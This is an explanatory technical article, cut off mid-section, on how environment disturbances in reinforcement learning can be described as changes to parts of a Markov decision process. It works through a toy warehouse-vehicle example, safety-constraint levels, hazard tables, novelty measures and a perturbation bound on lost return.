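# Environment disturbances as changes to a Markov decision process, and the safety limits of robustness, domain adaptation and out-of-distribution detection

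## Markov decision processes, environment changes and safety requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward that scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action, to increase the total reward. The policy is now usually a neural network. Researchers have used such policies to control robot hands, steer balloons through the stratosphere and regulate blood glucose.

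A neural network computes an output for any input of the right shape. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that the system therefore returns an action in every situation, including one that differs entirely from anything in its training. For example, a vehicle that learned to cross a warehouse on dry concrete will keep sending commands to its wheels after someone spills oil on the floor, and the commands will look no different. To determine whether those commands are safe, we first need a description of the environment exact enough to identify what changed, usually a Markov decision process (MDP).

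### A vehicle crossing a warehouse

An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, μ0). Haider and colleagues illustrated it with an automated guided vehicle that has to reach a destination without colliding. A toy version of that task, with invented numbers, can show each part of the tuple.

- S is the set of states: the loading bay, the aisle, two points on a track around the perimeter, the dispatch desk, and "collided".
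- A is the set of actions. At the bay the vehicle can take the aisle or the perimeter track; everywhere else it drives on.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. Workers walk in the aisle, so driving on from there leads to the dispatch desk with probability 0.98 and to a collision with probability 0.02. All other moves succeed.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward: −1 for every move, plus 10 for the move that reaches the desk.
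- μ0 is the distribution of starting states. Here the vehicle always starts at the bay.

"Markov" refers to an assumption about P: the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one crossing adds up its rewards,

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over everything that might happen. With γ = 0.9 the aisle takes two moves and has an expected return of −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.98 × 10) = 6.92. The perimeter takes three moves and comes to −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (−1 + 10) = 5.39. By this measure the best policy takes the aisle, and it hits a worker in 2 crossings out of 100.

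### Which factors a change can alter

A trajectory τ is the record of one attempt: starting state, action, next state, next action, and so on to the end. Its probability is

p(τ) = μ0(s0) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The environment determines the starting state. At each step, the policy then chooses an action and the environment determines the next state. If the policy picks the aisle half the time early in training, the trajectory from bay to aisle to desk has probability 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.98 = 0.49.

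That figure can change for two unrelated reasons. If more workers come into the aisle and the chance of getting through falls to 0.90, the figure drops to 0.45. If the warehouse stays the same but training continues until the policy always picks the aisle, it rises to 0.98. Only the extra workers are a disturbance, meaning a difference between the environment the policy was trained in and the one it acts in. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature for using "distributional shift" for both kinds of change and for gaps in a dataset. They reserve the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, and exclude differences in data that arise because the policy has been learning.

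For a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change after deployment, the bookkeeping gets simpler. The policy terms are the same before and after the disturbance and cancel from the ratio of the two probabilities (primes mark the changed environment):

p′(τ) / p(τ) = [μ0′(s0) / μ0(s0)] × ∏ₜ [P′(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)].

Only the starting distribution and the transitions remain in the ratio. Because the transition terms multiply, a small difference at each step can grow large over a long crossing. The ratio exists only for trajectories that were possible in training. If P gave zero probability to a pallet falling off a shelf, a trajectory that includes this event has no ratio. The policy terms do not always cancel, because running the same network at lower numerical precision on the vehicle's own hardware can change its actions without retraining, and Wibowo and colleagues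 treat this "policy implementation" as a separate component.

The formula does not include the reward. If the warehouse operator starts penalizing wear on the aisle floor, R changes and every aisle crossing earns less reward, but a frozen policy that does not take the reward as an input behaves exactly as before. S and A determine which trajectories are possible. For example, a second vehicle in the building adds its position to the state. We can sort warehouse hazards by the component each one changes.

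### What the agent observes, and which environment it is in

A real vehicle reads sensors; it has no direct access to the state. A partially observable MDP adds a set of possible observations and a mechanism p(o | s) that produces an observation from the state. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this mechanism as a function from states to observations, while the probability form leaves room for sensor noise. The trajectory formula gains a factor at each step:

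p(τ) = μ0(s0) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The policy may also use earlier observations, which the formula leaves out for brevity. Dirt on a camera lens changes only p(o | s), because the floor, the workers and the wheels stay the same.

Observations can also hide a disturbance. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. After the disturbance, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" 70 percent of the time. The initial state distribution and the observation function have both changed, but the distribution of starting observations is the same. The agent's own data can reveal the change only once the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

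A disturbance can also make an environment partially observable. The vehicle's sensors do not measure floor friction. While friction stays constant, this does no harm, because its effect is the same on every run and the policy can learn it from experience. After friction changes, the same reading and action lead to a different result, and a single reading is not enough to tell why. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an environment treated as fully observable in training becomes partially observable once something perturbs it.

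Friction is an example of a context, a parameter that selects one MDP from a family. In Kirk and colleagues' definition of a contextual MDP, the context can set the rewards, transitions, starting distribution and observation mechanism, but not the actions. It stays constant within an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. In their example of a road vehicle, the city affects where a journey starts, weather and daylight affect what the cameras show, the road surface affects the transitions, and the passenger's destination affects the reward. A disturbance is then a context outside the training set. In OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, a collection of video games, the context is the seed that generates a level. The standard protocol trains a policy on 200 seeds and tests it on the full range.

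This formulation requires someone to identify the parameter beforehand. A context that is fixed for the whole episode also cannot describe a floor that gets wet halfway through a crossing, so in that case friction has to be part of the state. The family structure alone does not guarantee that a policy can handle new contexts. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct families in which no policy could do so without strong prior knowledge of them. In practice, engineers narrow the family by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to operate safely.

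### Tolerating a change, learning from it, reporting it

There are three main families of methods for dealing with disturbances. Robustness means that one policy performs acceptably over a stated set of disturbances, with no further learning. Domain adaptation uses data from the new environment to correct a policy learned in the old one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection does not change the policy, but raises an alarm when observations or transitions differ from those in training, so that a fallback policy, such as stopping, can take over. On the oily floor, a robust vehicle drives slowly enough for any friction above a stated value. An adaptive vehicle uses data from its skids to change how it brakes. A vehicle with a detector stops when it detects that its wheels are turning faster than it is moving.

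Two of these ideas are much older than deep reinforcement learning. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) traces them to control engineering. Robust control uses one fixed controller designed for every disturbance within a known bound, so it depends on that bound being right. Adaptive control keeps adjusting the controller to the current parameters. It requires knowing the mathematical form of the uncertainty in advance, and it tends to overfit to the latest observations.

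It therefore matters whether a method may use data from the new environment before the policy acts there. Kirk and colleagues exclude domain adaptation from their survey because a zero-shot test allows no such data. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Haider and colleagues, reviews the three families and finds that clear boundaries between them are hard to draw in safety-critical problems. Part of the difficulty is that none of the three definitions mentions harm.

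### Reward and safety requirement

Safety engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, and risk as the probability of a harmful event times its severity. A safety requirement applies this definition by setting a limit on specified events. Haider and colleagues (2024) illustrate how a safety requirement differs from the task with the example of an autonomous vehicle in an unknown situation, which is allowed to slow down and lose time but should never crash.

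A designer can try to express the difference in the reward by subtracting a penalty for each collision, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In the toy warehouse, each point of penalty lowers the aisle's expected return by 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the aisle keeps a higher return than the perimeter until the penalty passes 85. Even a penalty of 50, five times the delivery bonus, would not change which route is better. The threshold also depends on how often collisions happen in training. In a simulator with collisions in only 0.5 percent of aisle crossings, the penalty would have to exceed 370. Choosing a penalty also means deciding how many deliveries are worth one injury, and few designers would state that number if asked directly.

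Alternatively, the safety requirement can be kept separate from the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard form, the constrained MDP, as an ordinary MDP plus a set of constraint parameters, typically a safety cost c(s, a), a discount factor for that cost, and a limit. (Constrained and contextual MDPs are both abbreviated CMDP.) The goal of training is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limit. In the warehouse, the cost is 1 at a step where the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise.

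### Three levels of safety claim

How firmly does a policy respect the limit? Haider and colleagues (2024) take over three levels from Brunke and colleagues. With c for the cost, d for the limit and k for the time step, they are:

- Level I: E[Σₖ c(sₖ, aₖ)] ≤ d. The expected total cost stays below the limit. A single run may exceed it. In the original scheme this level also takes in methods that merely discourage breaches with a penalty.
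- Level II: Pr(c(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ d) ≥ p. The cost stays within the limit with probability at least p.
- Level III: c(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ d at every step, guaranteed.

In the warehouse example, expected collisions per crossing must not exceed 0.05, and the probability of a crossing without a collision must be at least 0.95. The aisle may be quiet, as in training, or so busy that 10 percent of crossings end in a collision.

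| | Aisle, quiet | Aisle, busy | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I: at most 0.05 expected collisions | holds (0.02) | fails (0.10) | holds (0) |
| Level II: no collision with probability 0.95 or more | holds (0.98) | fails (0.90) | holds (1) |
| Level III: no collision at any step | fails | fails | holds |
| Expected return | 6.92 | 6.20 | 5.39 |

The route with the lowest return is the only one that passes at every level. When the collision rate in the aisle goes up fivefold, the return drops by only about a tenth, so someone who monitored only the return might not investigate. This problem is general because expected return is an average of R. If R leaves out the cost, the return does not reflect it, and if R includes the cost, enough successful deliveries can offset a collision. No return, however high, implies that a route meets level I, let alone II or III.

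Levels I and II give the same results in the table only because a collision ends the crossing, so no crossing can have more than one. They can differ when a breach can last or recur. Suppose the warehouse also forbids stopping in front of a fire exit. A vehicle that stalls there for 50 steps in one crossing out of 100 has an expected cost of 0.5 and a breach probability of 0.01. A second vehicle that stops there for a single step in 40 crossings out of 100 has an expected cost of 0.4 and a breach probability of 0.4. Only the second vehicle meets a limit of 0.45 on expected cost, and only the first meets a requirement that 95 percent of crossings be free of breaches.

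Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so an expected count below 0.05 guarantees a crossing with no unsafe steps with probability at least 0.95. The expected-count rule is stricter than necessary, because it also excludes policies that meet the probability requirement, such as the staller's. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise explain that the right choice of cost can make a cost constraint imply a probability constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

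The Level II formula can mislead because it applies to each step separately. If a crossing takes 100 steps and each is independently safe with probability 0.99, only about 37 percent of crossings have no breach. Mestres and colleagues instead apply the probability to the whole trajectory, which is closer to what a warehouse operator would mean by "99 percent safe".

Haider and colleagues (2024) report that methods from control theory handle the stronger levels, II and III, fairly well when a model of the dynamics exists and the problem has few dimensions, and that most reinforcement learning works at level I. Wachi and colleagues report that policies under almost-sure constraints, which must hold with probability 1, usually earn less reward.

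All of these claims are about trajectories, which depend on μ0 and P as well as on the policy. Mestres and colleagues state this dependence explicitly in their definitions. They prove that, with high probability, any breach of the constraint during training with their method stays within a bound. They then run policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, but acknowledge that these experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions. Even if the experiments met them all, a result about trajectories under a simulator's P would apply to the physical robot only to the extent that the two sets of transitions agree. The same limit applies at level III, because a guarantee for every step covers only the transitions that the model allows. According to Haider and colleagues (2024), researchers in this field evaluate safety almost exclusively in the training environment.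 In the warehouse, that would mean testing the aisle only when it is quiet, where the policy passes at levels I and II. On a busy day, with only one row of P changed, the same frozen policy fails at both levels.

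## A warehouse vehicle whose hazards are sorted by component

The busy aisle differs from the quiet one in a single row of P. At a workshop on AI safety in August 2021, Haider and colleagues proposed that engineers describe every disturbance this way, by naming the parts of the MDP that have changed. In their warehouse example, the automated guided vehicle (AGV) faces hazards that were absent from its training, such as workers, a new layout or noisy sensors.

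Researchers who study the gap between training and deployment use the terms transfer learning, domain randomization (training in many randomly varied simulators), novelty detection, distributional shift, robust reinforcement learning and operational design domains. Haider and colleagues made their proposal because they think these concepts have unclear boundaries and allow several interpretations in reinforcement learning. An engineer needs a clear boundary to decide when the vehicle may keep driving and when it has to stop.

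### Regions that overlap

Haider and colleagues distinguish six regions:

- The training environment contains all the situations the agent can encounter during training.
- The known environment contains the states it has already explored.
- The testing environment is the region it can reach after deployment.
- The novelty region is what it can still explore during training.
- The robustness region contains the novel states it has to handle.
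- The OOD region contains samples from a different distribution.

If the warehouse simulator includes a side corridor that the vehicle has not yet entered, that corridor belongs to the novelty region. A loading dock that the operator builds after deployment is in the testing environment but outside the training environment. If the vehicle has to deliver there, the dock is also in the robustness region, and because sensor readings there follow a different distribution, it is in the OOD region too. The robustness region is defined by what the operator requires of the vehicle, and the OOD region by a statistical comparison. The definitions do not set a boundary between these two regions, so the engineer cannot use them to decide whether the vehicle should enter the dock or stop in front of it.

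The busy aisle is even harder to classify. The vehicle passes through the same states as in training, and only the odds of a collision are different. Because the states are all known, the OOD region covers this case only if "samples" means transitions as well as states.

### Seven hazards and five columns

Haider and colleagues therefore replace the regions with a table that has a row for each hazard and a column for each of S, A, P, R and μ0. The version below keeps their hazards and number of marks. The components and reasons are reconstructed from the definitions of the tuple, so the original columns may differ.

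| Hazard | Marks | Components (reconstructed) | Reason (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers interacting with the AGV | 2 | S, P | The state now includes people, and they move on their own |
| Other robots interacting with the AGV | 2 | S, P | The state now includes other vehicles, and they move too |
| Changed warehouse layout | 1 | P | A move that used to succeed now ends at a shelf |
| Multiple goals | 1 | R | Arriving at other places also earns a reward |
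| Unusual starting position | 1 | μ0 | The vehicle starts where it never started before |
| Malfunctions of the AGV | 2, one in brackets | (A), P | Some commands may be unavailable, others have a different effect |
| Noisy sensors | 1 | S | The agent receives a wrong state |

The bracketed mark for malfunctions is to the left of the plain one. This is consistent with the marks referring to A and P, but other pairs are possible. It would make sense for the brackets to indicate doubt about A, because when the steering jams, an engineer can either remove "turn left" from the set of actions or keep the command and record in P that it has no effect.

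Haider and colleagues conclude from the table that each hazard traces back to one or at most two components, that the mapping is straightforward, and that it helps to isolate safety-relevant issues, which engineers can then detect and handle more easily. The proposal aims only to describe disturbances formally. They treat identifying a change and reacting to it as a separate problem, and they leave for future work how the decomposition could add robustness.

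Even if the table only describes hazards, it is useful because different components call for different tests. To check an unusual starting position, an engineer can leave the simulator's physics alone and start the vehicle from many places. Handling multiple goals requires changing the policy itself, because a frozen policy that does not take the destination as an input will drive to the old destination no matter how much the engineer varies the floors and starting points. The engineer can fix this by making the destination an input, and that change alone moves the hazard from the R column to the S column.

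### One oil spill in three columns

Low friction illustrates how much the choice of state matters. Suppose a vehicle drives at 2 metres per second towards a worker standing 1 metre ahead. Its stopping distance under full braking is v²/(2fg), where v is its speed, f the friction coefficient of the floor and g = 9.81 m/s² the acceleration due to gravity. The vehicle stops after 0.34 metres on dry concrete (f = 0.6), but it would need 1.36 metres on an oily floor (f = 0.15), so there it hits the worker.

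Suppose one engineer defines the state as the distance to the worker and the speed, (x, v). Friction is then hidden, and the spill changes P: the same state and the same braking command now lead to a higher speed at the next time step. A second engineer includes friction in the state, (x, v, f). The two descriptions are related by

P_f(x′, v′ | x, v, a) = P*(x′, v′ | x, v, f, a).

The left side is a family of transition functions, one for each floor, and the spill swaps one for another. The right side is a single function, the physics of braking, which is the same on every floor, and the spill only feeds it a value of f that never occurred in training. If the floor is oily from the start of the crossing, the second engineer would record a change in μ0. If the specification allowed only friction values between 0.4 and 0.8, the oily floor would lie outside S, and the entry would belong in the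 S column. If the oil spills halfway through a crossing, and friction never changed during a crossing in training, the rule for how f evolves has changed, and the entry goes back to the P column.

Researchers use both descriptions. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021) uses a transition function that depends on hidden parameters, which can change only at the start of an episode. In *TEA*, Ormancı, Swazinna and colleagues (2025) add a learned summary of the environment's dynamics to the state, so that one policy can work under dynamics it has not seen.

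The same ambiguity applies to workers. The toy warehouse's state doesn't include worker positions, and people appear only as the 0.02 chance of a collision. More people in the aisle therefore change only P, although Haider and colleagues mark two components for this hazard. If the state included worker positions, S would change as well. Two teams that define the state differently can put the same hazard in different columns without either making a mistake, so a hazard table is hard to interpret without the definition of the state.

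The vehicle hits the worker however the hazard is described, and some protective measures, such as a speed limit, also work regardless of the description. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle stops on the oily floor in 0.34 metres, the same distance it needed on dry concrete at twice the speed. *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*, an article from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Haider works, mentions the standard ISO 3691-4:2020, which restricts an AGV's maximum speed according to the hazards in its current zone. Such a limit addresses the collision that the safety requirement is about, and applying it doesn't require deciding which column a hazard belongs in.

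### Noisy sensors and late commands

Sensor noise poses a different problem because the five-part tuple has no proper place for it. In the 2021 proposal's MDP, the agent observes the current state directly. The single mark for noisy sensors could plausibly go in column S or column P, but either choice causes problems.

An engineer could put the noise in S by treating the sensor reading as the state. Suppose a parked vehicle's sensor reports whether a worker is near or far and is wrong 20 percent of the time. The worker stands still and, before any readings, is equally likely to be in either position. After the readings "far, far", the next reading is "far" with probability 0.76. After "near, far", that probability is 0.50. The current reading and the vehicle's action are the same in both cases, but the probability of the next reading differs. The readings therefore violate the Markov assumption,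 and no function P(s′ | s, a) can describe them.

A collision depends on where the worker actually stands. If the engineer put the noise in P, the model would wrongly describe the worker as jumping back and forth.

One repair is to define the state as a pair, the worker's true position and the latest reading. P can then generate a noisy reading at each step, and the Markov assumption holds again. But the policy may use only the reading, and the tuple has no entry for this restriction. A partially observable MDP adds one, the observation function. *CROP* (2023), which presents a method for policies that receive shifted observations, writes this function as O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁). A reading can then depend on the last action as well as the state, as when a camera image blurs because the vehicle has just braked. The five-component scheme of Wibowo and colleagues can also include the observation function.

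Other hazards do not fit a single column, even with observations added. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robust policies, sorts changes by where they enter the interaction between agent and environment. Four of its six sources of change act on parts of the MDP interface: dynamics, observations, actions, and reward or cost. According to the documentation, no single component cleanly represents the other two, latency and semantic shift.

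Latency is the delay between the policy's command and its execution. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, a vehicle at 2 metres per second travels another 0.4 metres before it begins to slow down. During that time its motion depends on an earlier action, which P(s′ | s, a) leaves out. An engineer can restore the Markov assumption by adding the commands still waiting for execution to the state, but this changes both S and P even though the physical cause is a slow brake. A semantic shift in the library changes appearance or moves the goal. If the operator moves the dispatch desk and paints it another colour, both the reward and the camera image change.

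The 2021 table also omits the safety requirement, which is not a component of the MDP tuple. The library includes it in its category for reward and cost, where cost is the feedback used to evaluate safety and can change separately from the reward. Suppose the warehouse bans stopping in front of the fire exit only after deployment. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and starting positions stay the same, and a frozen policy behaves exactly as before, but a stop there that was previously acceptable now breaches the safety requirement.

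### Changes that leave the task unaffected

A hazard can also fit clearly into the table and do no harm. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (AAAI 2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues asked whether a noticeable change in the world counts as a novelty if it does not affect how well an agent performs its task.

Boult and colleagues measure dissimilarity and regret separately. Dissimilarity is how far a situation differs from everything in past experience, and a situation is novel when its dissimilarity exceeds a threshold. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss the best action would have caused. A change can therefore be novel and cause almost no regret, which Boult and colleagues call a managed novelty. So a harmless change usually counts as novel, but this depends on the dissimilarity function and threshold the designer chooses for each task.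 If the function gives zero dissimilarity to situations that are identical as far as the task is concerned, a harmless change does not count. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too early what matters to a task, because new situations can affect it unpredictably.

Boult and colleagues tested the distinction on CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Other quantities are hidden, including gravity, the strength of a push and any sideways force on the cart. Before each push, the agent simulates both options one step ahead using the original world's parameters, which it never updates. The researchers changed one parameter at a time and measured the average difference between predicted and actual observations over 20 random starts.

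Dissimilarity grew with the size of the change in either the strength of the push or the sideways force. Over a wide range of push strengths, the agent kept the pole up as well as before, although its predictions were wrong. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it tipped the pole out of bounds at once. But with a sideways force, performance fell steadily as the force moved away from the value the agent assumed. The sideways force changes which push is right, whereas a moderately stronger push still has to go in the same direction.

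In the hazard table, both are changes in P, because the actions are still left and right and the agent observes neither force. Both differ measurably from training, but their consequences are very different. An engineer who knows only which component changed therefore can't tell whether to worry.

Regret comes closer to what the engineer wants, but it is relative to the best available action, so low regret does not guarantee that the system stays within an absolute safety limit. In CartPole, if the sideways force exceeds the strength of a push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. Since even the best action fails, the agent's action has no regret, and the definition would count this fall as managed. Similarly, if crowds block every route in a warehouse, the vehicle may choose the best route available and still exceed the limit on collisions.

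A more cautious rule is to treat every unfamiliar situation as dangerous. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that this assumption replaces the question of which situations an agent can handle with the easier question of which situations it knows. In the article's example, a robot has learned to stack cubes, and in deployment someone replaces one of them with a larger cube or a sphere. Both look new, so a strict image-based detector would flag both, although the robot could still stack the larger cube. The article describes the assumption as "quite limiting". A warehouse vehicle that followed it would stop for every new colour of forklift. In 2024, Haider and colleagues used a robot arm to study how well alarms match accidents in practice.

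### Whether the size of a change measures its danger

The size of a change may determine how hazardous it is, if the component it affects does not. Small changes in the transitions and rewards should cause only small losses, and a short derivation gives an upper bound on the loss.

Let V(s) be the expected return of a frozen policy from state s in training, and V′(s) its expected return after the disturbance. S, A and the discount factor γ stay the same. R(s, a) stands for the average reward of action a in state s and always lies between 0 and Rmax. Two numbers measure the disturbance. The average reward changes by at most ε_R for any state and action. The transition probabilities change by at most ε_P in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of next states:

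½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε_P, summed over s′.

Each value equals the average reward of the next action plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one such equation from the other leaves three terms for every action the policy may take:

V − V′ = average of [ (R − R′) + γ Σ P′ (V − V′) + γ Σ (P − P′) V ].

Let Δ be the largest absolute difference between V and V′ in any state. The first term is at most ε_R. The second is at most γΔ, because it averages differences that are themselves no larger than Δ. For the third, V lies between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), the return from earning the maximum reward forever. Moving a share ε_P of the probability from the best next state to the worst therefore costs at most ε_P · Rmax/(1 − γ), which γ then discounts once. Together this gives

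Δ ≤ ε_R + γΔ + γ · ε_P · Rmax/(1 − γ),

and solving for Δ gives the bound:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · Rmax/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, ε_P = 0.01, ε_R = 0 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 99, and the highest possible return is 100. If a policy earned the full 100 in training, the bound guarantees only that it will still earn at least 1 after a one percent change in the transitions. The bound is this large because of the squared term in its denominator, which reflects that a small change can act at every step and affect everything that follows. The bound is more useful over shorter horizons. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε_P, the maximum loss is 0.9 out of a possible 10.

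A loose derivation accounts for at most about half of the 99, as a simple example shows. A vehicle that earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs has a value of 100. If a disturbance gives each step a 1 percent chance of a permanent breakdown, after which the vehicle earns nothing, its value falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. If the 1 percent chance leads instead to a parallel lane where the vehicle keeps earning 1 per step, its value stays at 100. The total variation is 0.01 in both cases, because ε_P measures how much probability moves but not where the vehicle ends up. Any valid bound that uses only γ, ε_P and Rmax therefore has to allow for the breakdown, so it cannot fall below 49.75 at these values.

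Bono, Madan and colleagues report in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that a difference between the transitions in training and testing can even improve performance under certain conditions. They added measured amounts of noise to the transition function of existing MDPs and used the amount of noise as a distance between environments. They compare the problem to tennis, where a player who will compete outdoors might still do better to practise in a calm indoor hall.

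The toy warehouse gives the same result for safety. When the aisle becomes busy, the probability of reaching the desk falls by 0.08 and the probability of a collision rises by 0.08, a change of 0.08 in total variation. If that 0.08 instead goes to a worker waving the vehicle back to the bay, from which it tries the aisle again, the change is just as large, but the chance that a delivery ends in a collision rises only to 0.022. With a limit of 0.05 expected collisions, the vehicle fails in the first case and passes in the second.

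An engineer could still try to use the bound as a conservative test by replacing the reward with the safety cost. If the cost per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy with no breaches in training is certain to stay below 0.05 discounted breaches only if ε_P is at most about 0.000005. The test is less strict if a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the crossing. The total cost then cannot exceed 1, so the bound shrinks to γ · ε_P/(1 − γ) and ε_P may be as large as 0.0005. Even this looser limit is hard to verify by experiment. To rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a new outcome that occurs with probability 0.0005, the engineer needs about 6,000 trials in which it never happens, and those trials cover only one action in one state.

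## A gridworld in which five components are changed one at a time

A bound that uses only the size of a change has to allow for the worst change of that size. Wibowo and colleagues ran experiments instead. They trained three standard learning methods in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, and changed one component at a time to see which changes each method could handle. The list of components they chose differs from the columns of the hazard table.

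### One step as a product of five factors

In one step of interaction, the environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and pays reward r. The probability of the whole step is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The chain rule of probability allows a product like this for any set of variables. The modelling assumptions come from the variables that some factors omit. For example, the next state depends on the action but not on the observation. If the policy depends only on the observation, the third factor reduces to π(a | o).

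Each factor gives one possible source of a shift:

- The initial-state distribution determines where an episode starts and how the scene is arranged.
- The observation mechanism turns the state into sensor readings.
- The policy implementation turns those readings into an action.
- The transition dynamics determine the next state.
- The reward mechanism determines the reward.

The 2021 hazard table, which Fraunhofer IKS (2021) also presented on a poster, had columns for S, A, P, R and μ0. The new list drops the sets of states and actions (S and A) and adds observations and the policy implementation, so noisy sensors now have their own category.

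The first factor in the product is p(s), but the list contains only the distribution of initial states, p(s₀). At any later step, the distribution of states is a result of the other factors:

pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ pₜ(s) p(o | s) π(a | o) p(s′ | s, a), summed over s, o and a.

It therefore changes whenever the policy changes, even if the environment stays the same. The environment alone determines it only at the first step. An earlier version of the paper, titled *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, still listed p(s) as the source.

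The earlier version illustrates a change to the policy implementation by lowering the network's numerical precision in an example with two actions. At full precision, the network outputs values of −0.12 and −0.39, so the policy selects the first action. With 8-bit integers, the values are −0.26 and 0.07, so the policy selects the second.

A scaling error, not rounding, causes this flip. The calculation multiplies inputs, weights and biases by 127 each, so the product of input and weight is scaled by 127², while the bias is scaled by only 127. Dividing the sum by 127² then almost erases the bias. With consistent scaling, the integer calculation gives −0.12 and −0.39 again, and the agent chooses the first action. Rounding alone could flip the choice only if the two values were nearly equal. A scaling bug is a realistic fault, and it belongs to this component because the same trained parameters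 now produce a different action in the same environment.

### New data from an unchanged environment

A vehicle that is still learning may take the aisle more often each week, so its position logs change even though the warehouse does not. An engineer can check this by looking only at the moves in which the vehicle drove on from the aisle. If the share of those moves that reached the desk stays at about 0.98, the transitions have not changed.

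In their earlier version, Wibowo and colleagues counted the agent's own policy updates as an "internal" shift. They exclude these updates in the later version, which makes it easier to distinguish an environment that has become harder from an agent that has started to explore elsewhere.

Whether a policy change counts as an environment change depends on whose policy is learning. Suppose a second vehicle shares the aisle, and the first can get through only when the second waits. If more training reduces how often the second vehicle waits from 80 to 40 percent of the time, the first vehicle's chance of getting through falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The earlier version classifies this as an environment change for the first vehicle, which can neither see nor control the second vehicle's parameters.

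Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, raises a similar question. Suppose human drivers recorded thousands of crossings and never cut the corner at the loading bay. A policy trained on these recordings may cut it anyway, because the network has no data on that move and happens to overestimate its return. For trajectories that the drivers could have produced, the ratio between the new policy's probability and theirs is

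∏ₜ π(aₜ | oₜ) / β(aₜ | oₜ),

where β is the drivers' policy. The environment's factors cancel because they are the same in both cases. For a frozen policy in a changed environment, the policy terms cancelled and the environment terms remained. At the corner itself β is zero, so there the ratio does not exist.

Wibowo and colleagues classify this mismatch as a gap in coverage, separate from the five component changes, and leave its analysis to future work. The two problems need different remedies. Recordings of the missing moves in the same warehouse would close the coverage gap, but recordings from before an oil spill misrepresent how the vehicle brakes afterwards. A coverage gap can also cause an accident, since a vehicle that cuts the corner may hit a shelf in a warehouse where nothing has changed. A safety case that considers only changed components would not include that collision.

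### When the change happens

Wibowo and colleagues describe the timing of a change separately from its source. A component can change between training and deployment, so that the policy has to cope without further learning, or during ongoing interaction, while the agent keeps learning. Of eleven published experiments they classified, six involve a change between training and evaluation, three a change during interaction, and two both.

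The boundary depends on whether the learned parameters are updated after the change. In *RL²* (2016), Duan and colleagues trained an agent on small mazes and tested it on larger ones. The agent has a memory, so its behavior changes as it explores a maze, but its parameters stay fixed. Wibowo and colleagues therefore put this experiment in the first group.

A safety engineer also needs to know what the agent must experience before it adapts. In *Hybrid Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hickman, Lu and Prince trained an agent offline in a grid with 15 unsafe cells, then moved 2 to 10 of them. During deployment, the agent updates its model of the unsafe cells when it enters one. If the safety requirement forbids entering any unsafe cell, the agent has already violated it by the time it makes such an update.

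### A mirrored camera that hides two changes

The room with the mirrored camera shows how far the source of a change can differ from what the agent observes. The agent's true side and the side its camera shows have these probabilities at the start of an episode:

| True side | Image shows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |
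| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |

The image shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both columns, so the total variation distance between the two image distributions is 0. The distance between the two joint distributions of true side and image is 1, the maximum, because no pair that occurred before the change can occur after it.

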